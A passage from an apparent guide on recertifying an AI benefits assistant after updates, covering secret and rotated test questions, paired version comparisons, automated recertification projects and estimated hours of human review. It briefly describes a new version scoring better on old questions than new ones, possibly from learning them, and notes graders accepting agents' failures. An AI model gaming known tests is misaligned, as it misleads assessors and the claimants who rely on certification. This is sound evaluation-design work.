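
Pairing also can't replace the test for rare failures. If neither version discloses anything in 3,600 conversations, there are no differences to count, so the new version has to complete the whole zero-failure test by itself. A new version that is no worse than the old one may still be below 88%, so the assessor needs an estimate of its acceptable rate as well as the comparison.

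### Keeping questions secret and replacing them

The assessor, not the agency, should hold the test questions. When the assistant fails a question, a description of the failure and a similar example will usually give the agency enough information to fix the fault. If the assessor has to reveal the question itself, the question should move to the agency's own set of routine tests and no longer count towards the certificate.

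Test questions cannot be kept completely secret when the supplier runs the model, because every question passes through the supplier's computers. The agency's contract should forbid the supplier from training on test conversations. The assessor should also send the questions through ordinary accounts, so that nothing marks them as tests, and use some questions only once.

Each recertification should replace perhaps half of the questions with new ones drawn from recent enquiries. Replacing all of them would make the results hard to interpret. Suppose the assessor keeps 500 old questions, adds 500 new ones, and has both versions answer all 1,000:

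| | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 92% | 90% |
| New version | 94% | 86% |

The fair comparison is on the new questions, where the assistant's score fell by 4 points. Testing it only on the old questions would show a 2-point improvement. Comparing last year's 92% with this year's 86% would show a 6-point drop, but 2 of those points come from harder questions.

The overlap also shows that the new version does better on the old questions and worse on the new ones, which the new questions alone could not show. This suggests that the new version has learned the old questions, or that the engineers adjusted the instructions until it passed them. A gap of this size would rarely occur by chance if the two versions disagree on about a tenth of the questions.

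*FutureBench* (2026), a test set that its developers renew over time, uses McNemar's test to compare results on the same questions and an ordinary test for separate samples to compare one round of questions with another. An assessor who can no longer run the old version of a system would also have to use a test for separate samples and accept a less precise answer.

### What automation can renew

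Several projects aim to automate much of this. DNV's *CertifAI* describes one in which DNV, a certification company, and its partners developed tools for continuous certification. The project ran from September 2023 to August 2026 with €3,896,405 of EU funding. The tools keep a list of a product's software components, look for known vulnerabilities, assess risks, and help assemble the evidence into a structured argument. The partners planned five trials, in settings such as rail systems, smart grids and autonomous drones at sea.

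CertifAI is mainly about cybersecurity, where much of the work can be automated. When somebody publishes a new vulnerability, software can check within minutes whether the benefits assistant contains the affected component, but it can't check in the same way whether the assistant's advice is still good. DNV also says that auditors' use of AI to assess products that contain AI needs further research. Li's results show the risk, since graders accepted many of the failures of capable agents.

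Levy and Perl propose something closer to automatic recertification of behaviour. After a material update, an assessor would draw new samples from the same range of inputs, calculate the failure rate with RoMA, and compare it with the same limit. The test needs no access to the model's internals, so it could run as part of the developer's normal release process. They say it would avoid the administrative delays of traditional recertification. They have not yet tried it on a series of real updates, but list this as a priority for future work.

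The proposal would work best for an update that changes neither the system's use nor the kinds of failure that matter. People have to define the new range of inputs if it changes, and they have to step in when the scores don't follow the bell curve that RoMA relies on. An automatic scheme should record every attempt and limit how many count, because a developer who keeps retesting will eventually pass by luck.

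For the benefits assistant, the division could look like this:

| Evidence | What software can renew alone | When a person has to return |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Questions with known answers | The benefit rules change |
| Acceptable answers | The grader's pass rate, as an early warning | The model or instructions change, so the grader needs fresh marks |
| Disclosures | Simulated conversations, searches and log checks | The software flags a possible disclosure, or the assistant gets access to new data |
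| Limited literacy | Checks of sentence length, dates and links | The style or content of the answers changes noticeably |
| Difficult cases | Scripted cases, followed until staff open them | The number or type of forwarded cases changes |

Software could therefore do almost all the retesting after the April rate update, but a new model would require human evaluation again for at least three of the five rows.

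### Costs and durations

There seem to be no published figures for what it costs to recertify a changed AI system, or how long it takes. DNV says that CertifAI aims to reduce the time and cost of certification, but doesn't report any savings. Levy and Perl don't give a cost either. One auditor quotes four to eight weeks for AIUC-1, but that covers the whole certification process, not a retest after a change.

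The best available guide is the number of hours of human work. The figures below are assumptions for the invented example. They include double marking at five minutes an answer, one red teamer, and an hour with each of 40 claimants, but exclude recruiting the claimants, preparing the tests and writing the report.

| Work | New address filter | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' marking | 17 hours (100 altered answers) | 77 hours (400 fresh answers, with disagreements settled) |
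| Checking possible disclosures | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Red teaming | 8 hours | 80 hours |
| User study | none | 40 hours |
| Interviews and staff records | none | 16 hours |
| Total | 28 hours | 216 hours |

The filter requires about an eighth as much retesting because the assessor can show which answers it leaves unchanged. This is a good reason for the agency to put safeguards in separate components where it can, not only in the model's instructions. The 216 hours for a new model would probably be spread over several weeks, and recruiting claimants may take longest. The agency should keep the certified version in service until the assessor decides on the new one.
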